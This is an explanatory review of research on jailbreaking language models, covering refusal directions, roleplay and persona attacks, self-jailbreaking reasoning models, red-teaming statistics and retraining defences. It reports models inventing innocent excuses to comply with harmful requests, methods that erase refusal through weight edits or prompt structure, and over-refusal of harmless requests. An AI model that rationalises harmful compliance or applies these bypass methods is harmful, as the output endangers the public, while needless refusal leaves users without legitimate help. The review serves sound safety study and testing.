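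To fix this, Qi and colleagues proposed creating such examples artificially. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In half the training cases, they inserted up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on its own answers to ordinary instructions.

For each attack, the table shows the before-and-after attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. An AI judge graded the answers.

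| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older model's answers fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on one benchmark. But the optimised text still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, and none of the three types of attack tested used roleplay. A model that treats a request as innocent fiction may not recognise its answer as something it was trained to recover from.

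Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues found that keeping the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values during fine-tuning prevented most of this increase. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose this limit, but it can't make someone who has downloaded the weights use it.

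### One direction for refusal, or several

Researchers have also looked for the internal signal that makes a model begin with a refusal. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and between layers it represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and some properties of a text correspond to directions in this space.

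Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For each model, they took the difference between its average internal states on harmful and harmless instructions as a candidate direction for refusal.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" found that erasing one direction from a model's internal states stopped it from refusing most harmful requests, while adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous".

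Editing the weights makes the erasure permanent. After the edit, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests in a HarmBench test, up from 7%. The edited Llama 2 7B did so for 23% of requests with its standard safety instructions in the prompt and 80% without them. An attacker who can edit the weights can also delete these instructions, so they offer no protection in that case.

The experiment suggests that refusal can depend on a narrow internal signal, so a prompt alone may be enough to get an answer if it weakens that signal. Arditi and colleagues found that some computer-optimised jailbreaks do suppress this signal.

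Later work found that more than one direction in a model's activations can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They measured harmfulness at the user's instruction and refusal just after it. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal weakened while the harmfulness signal remained.

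*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related responses in three small open models, including replies to dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model could not perform. The researchers measured how similar two directions were by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

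Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of both harmful and harmless requests rose, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, the models rarely refused on safety grounds, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions.

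*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes a direction for refusals due to danger from one for refusals due to missing knowledge. Adding either direction increased refusals sharply in Llama models but only slightly in Gemma models. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that it remains unclear how many directions are needed to control refusal.

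### What roleplay changes inside a model

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a roleplay prompt could prevent a refusal without weakening the harmfulness signal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li tested this in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (August 2026), using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They took 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a harmless version of each with the same topic, grammar and output format. They then placed both versions in four professional roleplay settings, such as a historical case analysis.

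The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without roleplay, depending on the model and the collection, and between 0% and 10.4% with it, averaged over the four settings. For three of the models, the roleplay condition also dropped a short system message that called the model a helpful assistant, so their fall in refusals reflects both changes. Gemma's prompts had no system message in either condition.

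The researchers next measured how well the model's internal states distinguished harmful requests from their twins. Let r be the average difference between the two for plain requests, and δ the same difference under roleplay. Their score is

(δ · r) / (r · r)

where the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A score of 1 means that the original distinction is as strong under roleplay as without it, and 0 means that none of it remains along that direction.

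For AdvBench requests that the models stopped refusing, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that mark the start of the answer. The models still represented the distinction between harmful and harmless while processing the request, but much of it was missing where the answer begins. Gemma showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11, so the dropped system message can't be the whole explanation.

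When a model still refused under roleplay, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30, which is higher but still well below 1. So a weak signal makes a refusal less likely but doesn't rule it out. The two positions also reflect different context, because the request comes in the middle of the roleplay text and the answer starts after all of it. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the pattern as a clue to the mechanism and don't claim to have identified the pathway.

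The researchers obtained stronger evidence by editing the models' internal states just before the answer began. Restoring the missing difference brought refusals back, in some settings for every request that roleplay had affected. But they had derived this correction from the same requests, so the result looks better than it would on new ones. In a further test on separate requests, reversing the scenario's effect also increased refusals of harmful requests. However, refusals of the matched harmless requests rose too, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so the edit did not restore the models' judgment about when to refuse.

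The study also separated three parts of a roleplay prompt: the persona, the scenario around the request, and the instructions about the task and the form of the answer. It tested the models on every combination of the three. The table shows how much each addition raised the share of harmful answers, averaged over all models, all settings and both collections.

| Part added | Parts already in the prompt | Increase in harmful answers |
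|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Instructions | 38.4 points |
| Instructions | Scenario | 53.7 points |
| Persona | Scenario and instructions | 12.4 points |

This comparison added the persona last, when many answers were already harmful, so it had less room to increase their number. Even so, a scenario and a set of instructions produced most of the harmful answers without any assigned character. Training a model to resist only personas would leave it vulnerable to these prompts. The parts also strengthened each other, consistent with Wei and colleagues' 2023 finding that combined attacks usually worked far better than their components.

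### Changing the persona directly

A model may follow a persona assigned in its prompt closely or hardly at all. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, instead changed the persona inside the model. They derived an activation direction for a compliant character by comparing the model's internal states under instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. They then added this direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as the models responded to 313 harmful requests.

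The table shows how often the models refused. In the last three rows, the researchers added the persona and then removed a direction.

| Condition | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona direction removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona direction removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

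The recovery to 96.8% is limited evidence, because removing the persona direction immediately after adding it, in the same layer, largely cancelled the change before it could affect anything. The result from two layers later is better evidence, because the change had by then passed through more of the model. Removing the persona direction there still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction had no effect.

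Llama's refusal rate was 1.6%, but the researchers counted only 42.2% of its outputs as real bypasses of the refusal. They classed the other 56.2% as degenerate, a category for incoherent text and partial leaks, so the change damaged the model's writing as well as its safety.

The compliant direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where exact opposites would give −1. Adding the refusal direction in an early layer of the altered Llama left refusals at 2.6%, but adding it in two late layers raised them to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal under the compliant persona, but that the persona stops that signal from reaching the output. Their conclusion agrees with the roleplay study, although neither experiment shows that a typical roleplay prompt works by adding a compliant persona.

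Compliance is also distinct from abandoning the assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies a direction that tracks how far a model speaks as its default assistant rather than as another character. Zhong and Li found that their compliant direction was nearly perpendicular to this one, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13. A model could therefore lose its refusals and still sound like a polite assistant.

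Another experiment, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), tested whether personas act through refusal by removing the refusal direction from three models and giving them borderline requests under four persona framings. Removing the direction raised compliance from 75% to 100% in OLMo, from 90% to 100% in Qwen and from 70% to 95% in Llama. In OLMo, the differences between the personas almost disappeared. This would happen if personas acted through refusal, but anything else that raised compliance to 100% would also remove the differences.

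The relation between persona and refusal may also depend on a model's architecture. Most chat models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. Some newer models carry information forward in a running summary instead. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, September 2026) compares the two kinds and a hybrid.

Refusal looked similar across architectures. The researchers used a rotation that matched the internal states of Llama and Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, to translate Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba. Removing the translated direction raised Falcon-Mamba's rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%, while removing a random direction resulted in a rate of 9.0%.

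Persona attacks were the exception. The researchers built a defence that strengthens Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction whenever a detector flags a prompt as harmful.

| Attack on Falcon-Mamba | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Persona roleplay | 81.5% | 30.0% |

The same kind of defence did not reduce persona attacks at all on the transformer Mistral 7B. Bosco and Srinivasan needed a second direction to counter them, and that fix did not generalise.

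They report that the persona direction points away from refusal in the models that aren't pure transformers and toward it in the transformers. But they took these measurements at different places in the different architectures, which may explain the difference. Zhong and Li had also found that the persona direction pointed slightly away from refusal in two transformers. Whether it points toward or away from refusal may therefore depend on how researchers define and measure a persona.

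### How far small open models are a guide

The June, August and September studies relied mainly on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because reading and editing internal states requires access to the weights. The leading commercial models are larger, usually reason before they answer, and often run with separate filters. The refusal rates in these experiments therefore don't measure how often roleplay works on current frontier models, which would require red-teaming those models directly.

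The details of the mechanism may not carry over either. Even among small models, the effect of a compliant persona was much weaker in Qwen than in Llama, and correcting for a scenario caused far more needless refusals in Gemma than in Llama. The particular layers and angles are probably specific to each model.

A model can distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one and still fail to refuse, and this more general finding is more likely to hold elsewhere. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations could control refusal in models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, so size alone did not remove this weakness in the models of 2024. For closed models, only developers can check whether newer training methods have removed it.

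### Innocent framings that models supply themselves

A model can also stop refusing dangerous requests without any misleading framing from the user. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often train them on mathematics or programming. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that this harmless training can teach a model to invent excuses for dangerous requests. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested this.

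The researchers tested models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 plainly harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% of the time afterwards. These figures include some mild cases, because an AI judge scored the answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5 and the researchers used a fairly low threshold of 2.

Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed a chain of thought with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, in which the model assumed, for example, that the user was a student or that the question was hypothetical. Self-jailbreaking therefore explains only part of the decline in safety. Yong and Bach found none of the usual self-jailbreaking phrases in the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1, so that model, at least, had not copied these excuses from its new training data.

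The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked directly whether each request was safe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time.

The researchers examined 102 cases of self-jailbreaking in s1.1, where the model wrote a sentence excusing a request. They tracked one direction for compliance and another for how harmful the model represented the request to be. After the excuse, compliance rose by 3.1 on their scale and perceived harmfulness fell by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, compliance changed by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. Increasing the harmfulness signal after an excuse led the model to refuse more often.

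In the roleplay experiment, by contrast, the distinction stayed strong at the request, and the signal faded only where the answer began. A reasoning model produces a long stretch of text between the request and the answer, and the reasoning in that text can weaken the signal. Safety training on user prompts alone may therefore miss framings that first appear in the model's own reasoning.

Yong and Bach repaired s1.1 by retraining it with as few as 50 added examples of reasoning about safety rules. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests without getting worse at mathematics or science. About 37% of its safe answers still followed a chain of thought that contained an innocent excuse for the request, but the retrained model was less inclined to comply in general, so it usually refused anyway.

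## How red-teaming finds and counts the gaps

Testers find out how often today's leading products fail by attacking them directly. This is red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Testers choose which harms to look for, search for prompts that cause them, grade the answers, count the failures and publish the result. A different choice at any step can change the result a great deal.

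People did most early red-teaming by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they got larger, but the other types tested did not.

In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind automated the search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. The researchers found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Automation made such large counts possible, but the counts depended on which replies the classifier labelled offensive.

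Testers now often combine the two approaches, with people supplying the ideas and programs varying and running them. In one detailed public example, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, tested leading models from four American companies in June and July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

### Choosing the harms

A test needs requests that a model should clearly refuse. If a request also has innocent uses, some people will not consider an answer to it a failure, and the failure count will partly measure disagreement about what is harmful.

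The choice of test requests also affects how strong an attack looks. FAR.AI's *ClearHarm* is a set of 179 harmful requests chosen to have no legitimate use. FAR.AI found that many jailbreaks that seemed very effective on older collections were much less helpful for extracting strictly harmful information.

For the 2026 tests, Timm and colleagues built a set of 360 requests covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half state a harmful aim openly, and the other half are technical requests that state no aim but ask for information with little legitimate use. A question about how to get a gun for an attack on a crowd would not qualify for the technical half, because only its stated purpose makes it harmful.

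Two specialists rated each technical request. They mostly agreed, but less so in chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones. As a check, the researchers sent the requests to the models without any attack, and the models declined almost all of the chemistry and explosives requests.

Results for one kind of harm may not carry over to another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The developer had put extra work into defending against a narrow set of biological requests. A company can therefore truthfully report that a model is very hard to break while users are still getting toxic outputs from it.

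### Searching for inputs that work

FAR.AI's search starts from 67 building blocks, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of the blocks contain the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. The others add something to the request, such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

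Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 of these combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The researchers called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of the five domains.

Trying every combination on every request with four models would have taken 2.16 million conversations. The researchers instead tested in three rounds:

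1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least 54.

The first round took 240,000 conversations. Screening like this discards few good attacks. If successes are independent, a combination that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing the first round.

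These attacks are static, meaning the attacker fixes them in advance and does not adjust them to the model's replies. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which respond to those replies and can be stronger but take more resources to run. People adapt naturally in conversation. *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes* (Vivek, 2026) reports that researchers got past major chatbots' biological safeguards through persistent conversations.

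Other testers look for specific kinds of gaps. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful tasks from an industry benchmark in the styles of the humanities, keeping the same aim, to test whether models would still refuse them.

### Grading the answers

An attack succeeds only if the answer is harmful, which is harder to judge than whether the model refused. A model may apologise but still give harmful instructions, or agree to help but say nothing useful.

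FAR.AI used a language model to score each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on the first two and at least 0.5 on the third.

The choice of threshold can change a result severalfold. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 10 score at least 0.75 for compliance, 30 at least 0.5 and 45 at least 0.25. The attack success rate is then 10%, 30% or 45%, depending on the threshold, although the answers are the same.

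To check the automatic grader, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that people considered safe and missed 23.6% of those they considered real jailbreaks. If the true success rate is t, the measured rate should on average be

0.764 × t + 0.023 × (1 − t)

For a weak model, the missed jailbreaks matter more. An attack that really works on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, so it would usually not count as universal. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average.

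False alarms matter more when a model rarely fails. If an attack works on 0.1% of requests, the measured rate would be about 2.4%, and nearly all of the flagged answers would be harmless. Testers who want to measure very low failure rates therefore need people to check the flagged answers.

The formula assumes the grader errs at the same rate on every attack, which is unlikely. The grader's miss rate varied from 11.4% in cyber to 33% in biology. At 33%, even an attack that always worked would score 67% on average and usually fall short of the threshold. Ten combinations reached the threshold in biology on an older Grok model, so the grader probably misses successes less often for some attacks than for others. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber.

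Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change how the models compare, because error rates were similar across models. They did not check whether the instructions in the answers would work. Some earlier research found that jailbroken models give worse answers, but they cite newer work suggesting this effect disappears as models become more capable.

Because graders differ, researchers sometimes publish several verdicts on the same answers. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* page, for instance, lists 2,001 items from tests of five jailbreak methods, with each grader's verdicts shown separately.

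Even experts can disagree about whether an answer is a failure, so a tester could record the same exchange as a jailbreak or as good service. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, three days after its public release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the reason was a cybersecurity jailbreak, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after the jailbreak had been addressed. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic reporting that Fable refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The security researcher Katie Moussouris told the magazine that this was "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence.

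### What a count of failures shows

Two testers who use the same prompts and the same grader can still report different attack success rates if they allow different numbers of tries. If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each try, a tester who tries once per request reports 10%. A tester who makes ten independent tries per request and counts the attack as successful if any try works reports about 65%.

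The industry group MLCommons has a jailbreak benchmark that measures a model's safety first without jailbreaks, then with publicly known ones, and reports the difference as a "resilience gap". This separates the effect of the attack from failures that would have happened anyway. But a model that was unsafe to begin with can also have a small gap. A model that goes from 15% to 20% harmful answers has a smaller gap than one that goes from 1% to 20%, so readers need both scores.

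If testers find no failures at all, they can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the rate is p and they test n randomly chosen inputs. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly

p = 3 / n

With no failures in 10,000 tests, the rate is therefore below about 0.03%. This is reassuring for a single user but less so for a large service, where a million requests would produce 300 harmful answers at a rate of 0.03%. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

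The limit applies only to inputs like those tested. If the 10,000 prompts were plain requests in English, the result is almost no evidence of how the model handles roleplay, coded text or long conversations. The limit also doesn't cover an attacker who looks for a weak point instead of choosing inputs at random. Random testing can therefore support a claim of average completeness but not of worst-case completeness.

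Small failure rates also add up when an attacker resends a prompt. If each independent try has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the formula given earlier puts the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries at about 63%.

This calculation depends on how the failures are spread. A failure rate of 0.1% over 1,000 different prompts could mean that every prompt fails once in 1,000 tries. It could also mean that one prompt always fails and the other 999 never do, so an attacker would gain nothing by resending those 999. Testers who send each prompt only once cannot tell these two cases apart.

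### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer, rather than only whether it did so in a test. This likelihood is called the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that fails once in a million tries and one that fails once in 100 will usually both look safe in a single test, but the second is much more likely to produce a harmful answer when repeated.

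If n users each send one prompt and p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit harmful output, so the researchers tried to forecast the highest elicitation probability, p, in a much larger sample of prompts. They found that p tends to rise in a regular way as the sample grows, with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplying −log p by about the same factor, which is below 1.

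In a made-up example, the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying this factor repeatedly gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

| Number of prompts | −log p for the worst prompt | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
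| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but a million prompts are forecast to include one that produces a harmful answer about 7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in their sample, after taking logarithms twice. The method relies on extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

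They tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, much as in the automated search by Perez and colleagues. For most of the experiments, they calculated the tested model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer. This is fast because a model can compute the probability of a given text without generating it many times.

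Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some must have been very far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would lead a developer to think a model safer than it is. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

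Counting only one particular sentence as harmful is too narrow, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. The team therefore also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checking them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time.

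Red-teamers can also use such forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time overall, and 79% of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes future prompts will resemble those in the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers change their methods in response to the model. They also checked forecasts only for samples up to 1,000 times larger than the original, while a popular chatbot may get billions of requests a day. The method can warn a developer about rare failures under ordinary use, but it does not cover new kinds of attack.

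### Where current models stand

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. It worked with the leading companies and reported its findings so that developers could fix the vulnerabilities.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that one model took roughly 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. For the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack for biological misuse. For the later model, the work took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

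That figure compares only two models on one kind of harm. It also compares the cost of reusing someone else's discovery with the cost of making a new one.

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences rather than to models becoming smarter. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

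In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found an even larger difference between companies. The table shows how many universal jailbreaks they found and the estimated average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
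| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise helped a great deal. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the two searches mostly succeeded on the same pairs of model and domain, and their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs for Grok and Gemini. The developers could therefore have used random testing, which takes little effort, to find where their defences were weak.

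The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. The technical report counts any combination that works in even one domain, and most of those found by random search worked in only one. It therefore does not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the $58 attack on Grok is effective in every domain. The expert's combinations produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

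Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told a reporter that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He also said that Google tests extensively for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection. Anthropic credited its results to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not comment.

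Shah's objection has some merit, since FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers would help a real attacker. But the test covered only severe kinds of misuse, and an attack had to work on most requests in a domain to count, so one strange but harmless success would not have affected the result.

The security company F5 (2026) produced a similar ranking in August, with Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security leaderboard and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

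### Why the findings are compatible

Government testers broke everything they tried, while FAR.AI could not break two of its four models, partly because of timing. The institute's trends report covers models only up to October 2025, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had dealt with the June jailbreak.

The methods differ even more. The institute's experts could spend hours developing an attack for one model, while FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks and left out those that adapt to a model's replies. A model that resists all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations can still fail against a person who keeps trying new ideas. Davies says that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and he expects this to continue.

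In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators got detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that GAO ran four covert tests across two scenarios and that the chatbots refused at first.

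GAO's success does not conflict with FAR.AI's result for Claude, because GAO needed only one conversation that worked, not a method that would work on 75% of requests in a domain. GAO also tested the chatbots before Fable 5 came out. It had already concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

These results measure completeness in different senses. The institute's figures in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars both measure how hard it is to get harmful outputs, but for different kinds of attacker. GAO's tests show that some harmful outputs still get through, but there were too few tests to show much about how often.

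### Trained refusal or the whole product

Besides training the model, a company that runs a commercial chatbot may filter prompts and answers, monitor the model's reasoning, and ban suspicious accounts. FAR.AI tested the four companies' models through their online services, so its results apply to the whole product. The same is true of GAO's tests and most of the institute's tests of closed models.

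When an attack on such a product succeeds, the model must have written the harmful answer, so its trained refusal and every other layer failed. When an attack fails, outsiders often cannot tell which layer stopped it. The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore evidence of gaps in their safety training, but the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are not evidence that their training has no gaps. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

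Open-weight models show trained refusal more clearly, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that attackers with little skill could bypass DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that Kimi gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% under attack.

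The forecasting study by Jones and colleagues also measured the models themselves, because it used the probabilities they assigned to harmful text. The experiments on roleplay and refusal directions in small open models did too.

Kimi's two figures show that a model's low failure rate on direct requests can be a poor predictor of its failure rate under attack. A developer who had tested only direct requests would have accurately reported a refusal rate of 99.7%.

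One correctly graded harmful answer proves that a gap exists, and the developer can then retrain the model or add a filter, but no number of failed attacks can prove that there are no gaps. After 1,000 random combinations without a universal jailbreak, as many as 0.3% of all combinations could still work, which is roughly 300,000 in a space of 100 million. The expert's 500 failures suggest that the real number is much lower, but they can't show that it is zero. The space also leaves out any attack that isn't built from its 67 known parts.

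## Changes meant to close the gaps

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model on it, change what training rewards, keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or add filters around the model. Any of these can also make the model less useful, most often by making it refuse harmless requests more often. Researchers often measure this over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process.

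### Retraining on attacks that worked

The simplest fix is to train the model on successful jailbreaks, each paired with a refusal. This hardly helped in an August 2026 experiment by Shen, Fu and colleagues, reported in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*. They started with 1,000 harmful requests and had an attacking model rewrite each one until DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong open model, gave a harmful answer. The attacking model could choose from 17 tactics, including roleplay, claims of authority and gradual escalation, and needed about three attempts on average.

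The researchers then told DeepSeek-V3.2 that each of these prompts was a jailbreak. They had it explain the prompt's real purpose, how that purpose was hidden and why a model should refuse, and then write the refusal. They fine-tuned a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on different parts of this material. The table shows the model's attack success rate, averaged over four collections of harmful prompts.

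| Training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 66.7% |
| Jailbreaks with refusals only | 62.6% |
| Jailbreaks with one part of the explanation missing | 30% to 34% |
| Original requests with full explanations | about 21% |
| Jailbreaks with full explanations | 6.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the explanations, since even the original requests worked well once the refusals included them. This may be because a bare refusal contains no reasoning for the model to imitate in its chain of thought.

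It is harder to tell whether the gain carries over to new attacks. On HarmBench requests, four kinds of attack that the researchers had not used in training succeeded 30% to 43% of the time against the original model and about 1% of the time against the retrained one. But the researchers prepared these attacks against the original model and reused them on the retrained one without adapting them. The original model had also given harmful answers to 80% of HarmBench requests with no added attack, so either the attacks were weak or the researchers used a stricter standard for counting answers as harmful in this test.

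The researchers' own attacking model was harder to defend against. With up to ten turns per request, its success rate fell from 73% to 18%. That is a large improvement, but the same kind of attack that produced the training data still succeeded on nearly one request in five.

Retraining did not reduce the model's average score on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Scores fell for some other models. The smallest of the eight that Shen and colleagues retrained dropped from 73% to 62% on school mathematics problems. Shen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is a serious omission because a model trained to look for hidden intentions may start to find them in innocent stories.

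The method also needs a capable teacher model to write the explanations. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own, the success rate of attacks against it only fell to 62%. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 could explain attacks that had just succeeded against it, once they were identified as attacks. A leading model might therefore be able to learn from its own explanations.

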